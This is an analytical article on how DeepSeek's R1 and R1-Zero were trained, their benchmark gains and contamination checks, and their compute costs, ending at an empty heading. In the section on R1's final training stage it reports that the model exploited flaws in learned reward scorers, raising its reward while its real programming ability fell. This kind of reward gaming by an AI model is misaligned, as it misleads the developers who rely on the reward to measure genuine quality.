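Small changes in score mean little because the prompts may have differed. Developers often show a base model worked examples before the question. The fall on IF-Eval is consistent with DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero as hard to read and prone to mixing Chinese and English. None of the rewards in R1-Zero's training encouraged readable prose. DeepSeek built R1 to address these problems.

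R1-Zero scored 10 points higher on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from. OpenAI's o1 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on the same test. Since reinforcement learning alone can produce a gain of that size, o1's lead is not evidence that it has a different base model from GPT-4o or learned more facts in pretraining.

### What was in the pretraining text

R1-Zero had no example solutions to imitate during post-training, but V3-Base's pretraining data included many. That data contained so much mathematics and code that it included, in DeepSeek-AI's words, "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek-AI attributes the base model's early successes to this material, so "reinforcement learning alone" accurately describes the post-training but not where the ability came from.

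DeepSeek-AI states that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. The pretraining data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the answers would have come from OpenAI's earlier chat models, not from o1.

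After R1's release, the press reported that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to *Scientific American*. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check its claim. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the method worked well enough without such examples.

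DeepSeek-AI also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise AIME scores without any text from earlier reasoning models. But the gain was about 14 points, compared with 62 for R1-Zero, and it was measured against the fine-tuned version rather than the base model.

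V3-Base could also have seen the test questions, since its training text runs to July 2024, months after AIME 2024 took place. DeepSeek-AI deleted any passage that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or reference solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad offers a better check because it was held after the training text ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorised questions are unlikely to account for much of its AIME result.

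## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: which score counts as "before"

DeepSeek also built two finished products on V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model released in December 2024, solved 39.2% of the AIME 2024 questions. R1, the reasoning model that followed a month later, solved 79.8%. This gap of 40.6 points is about 22 points smaller than R1-Zero's gain, even though R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero. The gains differ because they start from different scores:

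| Model | Post-training | AIME 2024 | Gain over V3-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | none | 15.6 | |
| V3 | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 23.6 |
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| R1 | two rounds of each | 79.8 | 64.2 |

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, although R1 is often described as V3 with reinforcement learning on top. The 39.2% is therefore V3's score, not the score of an earlier stage of R1.

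The test conditions also differed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) averages V3's score over 16 runs, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. For R1, DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 answers per question and allowed 32,768 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the same 39.2% for V3, so DeepSeek-AI probably copied the result rather than rerunning the test. The tighter limit probably lowered V3's score only slightly, because chat models write short solutions. It would have cut off many of R1's answers, which averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of 2024 contest problems. The 40.6-point gain therefore includes the benefit of much longer answers.

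### Reasoning data inside V3

V3's score is a flawed "before" score mainly because V3 had already learned from a reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and used an internal version of R1 to help produce the ones for mathematics, contest programming and logic puzzles. The R1 solutions were accurate but overthought, badly formatted and too long, so DeepSeek-AI wanted to shorten them without losing accuracy.

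DeepSeek-AI trained an expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included each problem twice, once with its original solution and once with R1's solution and an instruction to reflect and verify. Over hundreds of reinforcement learning steps, the expert learned to combine the two styles even without the instruction. DeepSeek-AI then sampled solutions from the expert, selected the good ones and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek-AI also trained V3 itself with reinforcement learning, using GRPO and, for mathematics problems with definite results, a program that checked the answers.

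The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* tests the effect of the distilled data on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. One version of that model learned from short solutions and the other from the experts' solutions. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. The lengths are average tokens per answer.

| Training data for V2.5 | MATH-500 | Length | LiveCodeBench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
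| Short solutions | 74.6 | 769 | 31.1 | 718 |
| Distilled solutions | 83.2 | 1,510 | 37.4 | 783 |

Distillation cut the error rate in mathematics by a third and doubled the length of the answers. In programming, it raised the score by 6.3 points with answers only 9% longer, so longer answers were not the only reason distillation helped.

DeepSeek-AI gives no AIME score for this experiment, so how much of V3's 39.2% came from distillation is unknown, though other models' scores allow a rough guess. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 80.0% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on AIME 2024, while V3 scored 90.2% and 39.2%. On a straight line between those two models, the distilled V2.5's MATH-500 score of 83.2% corresponds to about 28% on the AIME, 12 points more than V2.5's actual 16.7%. If distillation helped V3 by the same amount, V3 would have scored about 27% without it, and R1's lead would be a little over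 50 points. But scores on the two tests don't track each other closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 78.3% on MATH-500 and 16.0% on the AIME.

DeepSeek-AI credits distillation for V3's strength in mathematics. V3 beat the next-best chat model in its comparison by 15.9 points on the AIME. The 40.6-point gap between V3 and R1 is therefore a low estimate of what reasoning training added to V3-Base. It is still the right figure for how much better R1 was than the existing chat model, but comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero is a better way to measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

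### How the score changed at each stage

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for the three intermediate versions, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. CNMO is the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows format instructions.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
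| Dev1 | fine-tuning of V3-Base on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | fine-tuning of V3-Base on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The examples for Dev1 came mainly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times each and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators and V3 then rewrote the reasoning in one language and in a conversational, first-person style. The rewriting was mainly meant to make the product pleasant to use. DeepSeek-AI warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek-AI's engineering rather than humanlike intelligence.

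Dev1 scored 18.9 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of training examples. Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, so the gap does not mean that R1-Zero lost reasoning ability through further training. Dev1 was trained to imitate a few thousand solutions, while R1-Zero was trained with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Imitation alone raised the score by 43.4 points from V3-Base's 15.6%.

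The next stage, reinforcement learning on Dev1, added 15 points. DeepSeek-AI used nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero but added a reward for the proportion of the chain of thought written in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-weight model, this reward stopped the model from mixing languages but slightly lowered its programming scores. Its mathematics scores held steady. DeepSeek-AI set the clip limit ε to 10 for this stage, so a correct answer keeps contributing to the update until it is 11 times as likely as when the model wrote it. Lower limits discarded too much of the update and hurt performance, while higher ones could make training unstable.

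DeepSeek-AI then used Dev2 to generate training data. It sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek-AI added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, partly taken from V3's fine-tuning data. Nearly half of the full set was mathematics, and the mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens each. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on this data started again from V3-Base, so DeepSeek-AI kept Dev2's solutions but not its weights.

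Dev3 itself therefore had no reinforcement learning, yet it matched R1-Zero on the AIME. It also scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2, whose solutions it was trained to imitate. That may be because Dev2's wrong solutions were left out of the training data, but the difference is little more than one AIME question.

The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests. DeepSeek-AI scored the general requests with learned models of human preference. It used these scorers only in the final 400 steps because, in longer runs, the model began to exploit their flaws, and its reward rose while its programming performance fell. The stage added 1.7 points on the AIME, or half a question. Its main effect was on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges the quality of answers to everyday requests. R1's score on that test rose from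 62.1% to 87.6%.

Nearly all of reinforcement learning's contribution to R1's AIME score was thus indirect. R1-Zero and Dev2 found good solutions through reinforcement learning, and V3-Base learned to imitate them. Counting only the final training stage would put reinforcement learning's effect at 1.7 points.

The extra stages also lowered scores on some benchmarks other than the AIME. R1 scored 9.3 points lower than R1-Zero on the CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond, but it wrote readable answers and followed instructions far better.

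### AIME 2025 as a fresh test

V3 and R1 share the same pretraining text, so a leaked AIME question could have raised both scores. The leak would widen the gap between the scores only if R1 benefited more from it. DeepSeek-AI's filter, which removes texts that share ten words in a row with a test question or its solution, also covered the mathematics data used in post-training.

A copied question can easily pass such a filter by accident. In a 30-word question, changing every tenth word leaves no run of ten unchanged words, so the reworded copy passes. A translation into Chinese, one of the two main languages of V3-Base's training text, would also pass. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that older benchmarks may be contaminated for this reason.

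AIME 2025 provides a better test because it took place after R1's release. DeepSeek-AI reports the results together with scores on the 2024 AMC 12, a first-round paper:

| | AMC 12 (out of 150) | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | USAMO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 61.7 | 6.2 | 123.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 2.0 | 104.0 |
| V3 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 131.3 |
| R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 | 256.7 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 141.0 | 12.0 | 261.0 |

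On the new exam, R1 solved eight more questions than V3, a gap of 53 percentage points. That is about 13 points wider than the 2024 gap, which should have shrunk if memorised questions had produced it.

The gap grew because V3's score fell from 39.2% on the 2024 exam to 22% on the 2025 exam, while R1's fell only from 79.8% to 75%. The average human score rose from 37.8% to 41%, so the new exam was not harder for people. V3's score may have fallen because its training data included some of the 2024 questions, but the fall could also be due to chance. DeepSeek-AI links only to the AIME II paper, so the 2025 scores may be based on 15 questions. In that case, a score of 22% would have a standard error of about 11 points from the choice of questions alone.

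V3 roughly matched the average human participant on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, it solved only about half as many questions as the average participant, while R1 solved nearly twice as many as the average participant.

The last column shows the qualifying index for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which DeepSeek-AI gives a threshold of 251.5. This index adds the AMC score to 10 times the AIME score, while MAA's current formula multiplies the AIME score by 20. V3 missed the threshold by 120.2 points. R1 cleared it by 5.2, but one more wrong answer on the AIME would have lowered its index by 10 points and put it below the threshold. The human figure of 123.7 combines the average of everyone who sat the AMC 12 with the average of the much stronger group that qualified for the AIME, so it does not describe a typical student.

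### Where R1 gained less

DeepSeek-AI also tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 competitions held in 2024, including olympiads and national team selection tests. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 solved 61.8% overall, with wide differences between subjects. It compares R1 with GPT-4o, so the gaps between the two models' scores do not measure the effect of training on a fixed base.

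| Subject | GPT-4o | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional equations | 32.3 | 73.4 |
| Number theory | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Algebra | 19.0 | 70.9 |
| Inequalities | 26.6 | 65.4 |
| Geometry | 13.5 | 59.2 |
| Combinatorics | 14.9 | 48.4 |
| Polynomials | 1.2 | 38.2 |
| Combinatorial geometry | 4.5 | 14.5 |

R1 did best on functional equations, which ask for every function that satisfies a given rule. A solver can often make progress by substituting special values, and can check a candidate by putting it back into the equation. Combinatorial geometry, which deals with arrangements of points, lines and shapes, has fewer routine methods like these and often depends on spotting a useful configuration. This may explain why R1 solved only one problem in seven there. R1's gain would have been much smaller on an AIME with more combinatorial geometry.

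Outside mathematics, V3 and R1 can be compared directly:

| Test | V3 | R1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6 | 53.3 | +3.7 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |

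The difference between R1's results on contest programming and software engineering matches how it was trained. A contest solution is a short program that a computer can test quickly. Software engineering tasks take much longer to check, which slows training, so DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on them. On IF-Eval, R1 scored far higher than both V3-Base and R1-Zero but slightly lower than V3.

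R1 also improved on V3 in non-technical subjects. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 16.1 points higher in engineering and 11.6 in law, but only 9.3 in mathematics and 2.6 in biology, where V3's scores of 84.2% and 88.1% left less room for improvement. DeepSeek-AI was surprised by similar gains in the humanities and social sciences on the easier MMLU, and suggests that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question.

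### Answers and written proofs

DeepSeek-AI calculated that R1 had qualified for the USAMO, where contestants write proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 and other reasoning models on the 2025 USAMO problems within hours of their release, giving each model four attempts at every problem. The four graders were mathematicians who had been on their countries' International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) teams or had reached the final stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each of the six problems out of seven points, so a perfect total was 42.

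| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 |

R1 solved 75% of the questions on the AIME but earned less than 5% of the points on the USAMO a few weeks later. The greater difficulty of USAMO problems explains part of the drop, but the graders also found errors that an answer-only exam does not penalise. Models tested a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, or called a crucial step trivial and skipped it.

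Petrov and colleagues trace some of these habits to training that rewards final answers. Many models put a result in a box even when the problem asked for a proof. For example, QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, correctly found that every even number satisfied the problem's condition, then boxed only the number 2. The explanation fits R1, whose reinforcement learning problems included no proofs. But the experiment does not prove that the rewards caused the low scores. Petrov and colleagues did not test V3 or V3-Base, so their results don't show whether R1's training improved its proofs a little, left them unchanged or made them worse.

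Proofs are difficult to reward automatically. When o3-mini graded the same solutions, with a marking scheme and a correct proof to consult, it gave R1 19.3 points instead of 2.0. A developer who used such a grader for reinforcement learning would have rewarded proofs that only looked convincing.

The four highest scores in the table came mostly from the two easiest problems. Of these four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public. The other three could have been trained on the problems or their solutions, so Gemini's score of 10.3 is the most reliable evidence that models were improving.

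In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a year later dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first to score 42. Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system in the same week, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote said that the organisers graded its solutions and that the rules forbade human help. Only seven of the 666 human contestants solved every problem. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42.

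R1's weakness on proofs was therefore not a lasting limit of language models. But these later systems come from different companies and have different base models, so their scores cannot show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining.

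## How much compute R1's reinforcement learning took

DeepSeek reported using 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and 2.66 million to pretrain V3-Base, a ratio of 3.8%. In FLOP, the ratio was probably between 0.2% and 0.5%, estimated from the run's published settings. The FLOP ratio is lower because the chips did far less arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning than during pretraining.

### GPU-hours and dollars

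DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. It published the figures in September, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek ran 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, and for roughly another 80 hours to train R1. The supplement's dollar figures assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

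| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of pretraining GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5% |

The last column uses the 2,664,000 GPU-hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives for pretraining. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours for context extension, which taught the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The R1-Zero run, which raised the AIME score by 62 points, took fewer GPU-hours than context extension did. Including context extension in the base model's compute lowers the shares slightly, to 3.6% for R1-Zero and 5.3% for the total.

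Pretraining V3-Base took about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek could have used R1-Zero's chip time to pretrain it on 0.56 trillion tokens beyond the original 14.8 trillion. The run was still large for post-training. Post-training the chat model V3 took only 5,000 GPU-hours, about a thirtieth of the total for R1.

DeepSeek does not break down the 41,000 GPU-hours for R1, which presumably cover both rounds of reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning. The main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained on it two or three times. At the speed of pretraining, those two or three passes would take about 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. Nearly all the rest must have gone to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used 9.7 GPU-hours per step on average, and at that rate the 1,700 steps of R1's last round would have taken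 about 16,500 GPU-hours.

### The same run in FLOP

Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. For R1-Zero, the equivalent formula is

steps × answers per step × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Four of the five inputs are known or easy to estimate. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, and the model has 37 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it.

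The average length of an answer is less certain. *DeepSeek-R1* plots the length during training but does not state an overall average. Epoch AI estimated an average of about 4,000 tokens from the plot in the first preprint, which covered about 8,000 steps. Later steps had longer answers, so the average for the full run was probably higher. The table uses averages of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, as well as the extreme case in which every answer reached the length limit. DeepSeek doubled that limit from 32,768 tokens after step 8,200.

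| Average answer | Tokens written | FLOP | Share of pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 27 billion | 0.8 × 10²² | 0.24% |
| 10,000 tokens | 53 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.48% |
| 39,700 tokens (every answer at the limit) | 211 billion | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% |

Even the extreme case gives only half the 3.8% share in GPU-hours, so uncertainty about length cannot explain the difference between the two measures.

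The figure of 8 FLOP is somewhat low. GRPO also runs every answer through a reference copy of the model, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, adds more as answers get longer. Epoch AI estimates that for V3 it doubles the compute needed to generate a token, from 2 FLOP per parameter to 4, when the text reaches about 4,000 tokens. Including both raises the total to 12 FLOP and the range to between 0.36% and 0.72% of pretraining compute.

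### A mismatch in the step count

The number of training questions provides a check on the step count. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that these steps made up 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training questions, which implies a set of 208,000. But DeepSeek lists only 80,000 reasoning questions, which would mean 4.2 passes.

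Counting the problems differently does not resolve the mismatch. DeepSeek mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems that may not be in its total for programming, and including them gives 3.8 passes. Adding all 78,000 general questions on helpfulness and harmlessness, which DeepSeek used for R1 but not for R1-Zero, still gives 2.0 passes.

R1-Zero may have trained on more questions than DeepSeek describes, or one of the published numbers may be wrong. If the 80,000 questions and 1.6 epochs are both correct, the model wrote only about 2 million answers, and the FLOP estimates above are 2.6 times too high. The estimates are unlikely to be much too low. If each of the 10,400 steps had been a whole batch of 8,192 answers, rather than one of the 16 updates DeepSeek made from each batch, the run would have gone through the 80,000 questions 67 times, compared with the reported 1.6.

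### Why the chips did so little arithmetic

Dividing FLOP by chip time gives each chip's average speed. This was about 340 trillion FLOP per second in pretraining and between 22 trillion and 43 trillion in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which was 8 to 16 times slower. The H800's peak speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that DeepSeek used for much of V3's pretraining, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). Pretraining therefore ran at about 17% of the peak speed, and reinforcement learning at between 1% and 2%.

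In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to produce them one at a time. For every new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic if it is writing only one answer. When it writes many answers at once, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

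V3's design makes this harder because different tokens use different parts of the network. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large batch of answers may require the system to load nearly all 671 billion weights, not just the 37 billion that one token uses. V3 must therefore generate far more answers at once than an ordinary model to use the chips well. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time on 512 chips, or only 16 per chip.

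Text generation can be more efficient than this. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a server with eight H100 chips, which are similar to the H800, produced 22,300 tokens per second with a DeepSeek model. R1-Zero's run averaged between about 580 and 1,170 tokens per second for every eight chips, including the time spent on updates. At the rate LMSYS measured, DeepSeek could have generated all of R1-Zero's answers in 5 to 10 hours. The updates would have taken another 9 to 19 hours at the speed of pretraining. The total would have been 15 to 29 hours, compared with the 198 that the run took. This comparison overstates how much time DeepSeek could have saved, because LMSYS tested with 2,000-token prompts and each new token takes longer to generate when an answer is already very long.

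Waiting for the longest answers probably accounts for much of the remaining time. The run had 650 batches of 8,192 answers, and each batch took 18 minutes on average, including the updates. Epoch AI says DeepSeek served its users at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. Most answers would have finished much earlier, leaving many chips mostly idle. DeepSeek reduced the delay by having the model draft several tokens ahead. It also spent time moving models in and out of the chips' memory between writing answers, scoring them and updating the weights.

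Later systems avoid some of this waiting. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested a method in which some chips write answers continuously while others update the model (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025). The chips writing answers receive new weights as soon as the weights are ready, even in the middle of an answer. This method reached a similar final performance to one that generates answers in large batches, but it used less compute because the chips were idle less often. The number of GPU-hours a reinforcement learning run takes therefore depends heavily on the software.

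### Which ratio to use

GPU-hours are the right measure for questions about money and hardware, because DeepSeek had to pay for its chips whether they were busy or idle. By this measure, reinforcement learning added about 5.5% to the cost of pretraining, or 3.8% for R1-Zero alone.

Curves indexed by training compute normally measure it in FLOP, so FLOP are the right measure for placing R1-Zero on one. By that measure, R1-Zero had less than 1% more training compute than V3-Base. Using 3.8% instead would count idle chip time as training.

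Published comparisons often don't distinguish shares of GPU time from shares of FLOP. Khatri and colleagues describe R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours as 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, divides 147,000 GPU-hours by 2.8 million and concludes that DeepSeek used about 5% of its compute in post-training. Both figures are correct as shares of GPU time, but a reader who takes them as shares of FLOP will overestimate reinforcement learning's part roughly tenfold.

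GPU-hours are also hard to compare between chips. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly as many as R1-Zero, but it used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and trained a model with only 8 billion weights.

### Epoch AI's estimate before the disclosure

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning from the first preprint and DeepSeek's earlier papers. It arrived at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of pretraining, and about $1 million. DeepSeek's later figures show which assumptions were wrong:

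| | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Average answer | 4,000 tokens | 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (assumed) |
| Tokens written | 2 trillion | 27 to 53 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²² |
| Cost | $1 million | $202,000 |

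Epoch AI's estimate of the number of answers per step was 128 times too high. Its estimates of the number of steps and the answer length were too low, which offset part of the error, so its total in FLOP was about 40 to 80 times too high.

Epoch AI had taken the 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that these numbers were the largest source of uncertainty. It thought 512 questions per step was also plausible, which would have halved the estimate. The error may have come from the term "batch size", which DeepSeek uses for R1-Zero to mean the number of answers, not questions. If the earlier figure of 1,024 also counted answers, it referred to 16 questions with 64 answers each.

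Epoch AI overestimated the amount of arithmetic, but its cost estimate was only five times too high because it also overestimated how fast the chips would work. It assumed they would be as fast as in pretraining. For reinforcement learning to cost as much as pretraining, they would have to be five times slower, which Epoch AI considered unrealistic. They were in fact 8 to 16 times slower, but the run was still cheap because it needed so much less arithmetic than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI's time estimate was close, at seven to eight days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek took just over eight days on 512.

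Epoch AI was therefore correct in its main conclusion that R1's reinforcement learning cost much less than V3's pretraining. Its final estimate for all the training that turned V3-Base into R1 was about $1 million, while DeepSeek later reported $294,000.

### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek's table covers the runs that produced the released models, but very little of the work leading up to them. Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia's older A100 chips. The table excludes these trials because it lists only H800 hours. DeepSeek also describes several unsuccessful attempts but gives no GPU-hours for them. The V3 figures also exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

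The table also does not list the internal version of R1 that DeepSeek used to produce some of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek has not disclosed how it trained this model or how much compute that took. If it was a separate model that took as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, including it would raise the total from 5.5% to 9.3% of pretraining. If it was an early version of R1-Zero, the table may already include some of its compute.

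The figures also exclude salaries, including those of the people who rewrote and checked R1's training examples. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out in *DeepSeek Debates* that the roughly $6 million reported for V3 covers only chip time for the training run. A team worked for several months to develop one of V3's main innovations, a more compact form of attention. SemiAnalysis is confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. That hardware served all of the company's work, not just R1, but the total gives a sense of what a company might need to develop such a model from scratch.

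These omissions matter less for comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero, because failed experiments on other models did not change R1-Zero's weights. The omissions matter a great deal for estimating how much a competitor would have to spend to discover the method.

### The $294,000 headline

Several news reports presented $294,000 as the cost of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* said DeepSeek had needed that amount to train R1. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, compared the figure with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The story did not mention the cost of V3, and the only run it reported was the 80-hour one on 512 chips, which comes to $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the $294,000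 was for R1-Zero's 198-hour run.

Scientific American reported that the $294,000 was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, but wrote in the article's subheading that DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000.

At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, pretraining and context extension cost $5.57 million in chip time. Adding the $294,000 brings the total for R1 to about $5.86 million, so the $294,000 is 5% of the total. It is a reasonable estimate of the chip time for a developer who downloads V3-Base and already knows which methods work. A comparison with the cost of training another company's model from scratch should use the $5.86 million, and is fair only if the other company's figure also leaves out research, staff and failed runs.

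## Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off: better training or longer answers

o1 and R1 differed from the chat models before them in two ways at once: they had more reinforcement learning, and they wrote much longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to vary the length while the training stays fixed. Users can switch its "extended thinking" on or off, and developers can cap the number of thinking tokens at any value up to 128,000. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the switch does not call up a second model but gives "the very same model" more time. The weights are identical, so any gap between the two scores comes from how the model answers.

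Anthropic released the model on 24 February 2025. The benchmark table in its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), gives these scores on AIME 2024:

| Model and setting | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on, best of many answers | 80.0 |

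For the last score, Anthropic sampled many answers to each question and used a learned scoring model to choose one. Towards AI described the rise from 16.0% to 61.3% as a big jump from the previous model. Turning thinking on accounted for 38.0 of those 45.3 points. The other 7.3 points, or about two questions out of 30, are the difference between the two models without thinking.

Another group also found a large gap between the modes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 60.0% with thinking and 30.0% without on the harder of its two mathematics tests.

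Anthropic also plotted the AIME 2024 score against the maximum number of thinking tokens it allowed. The score rose with the logarithm of that limit, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The model generally stopped well before reaching the limit.

Claude's scores may understate how much reasoning training can raise contest scores, because Anthropic optimised the model somewhat less for competition problems than for practical work. R&D World reported that xAI's Grok 3 scored 83.9% on the same exam.

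The jump also appeared on AIME 2025, which was held in February 2025, too late to be in either model's training data. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2025) reports five-run averages of 4.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Memorised questions cannot explain this 54.7-point gap, which is nine points wider than the gap on the 2024 questions.

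### What "thinking off" still includes

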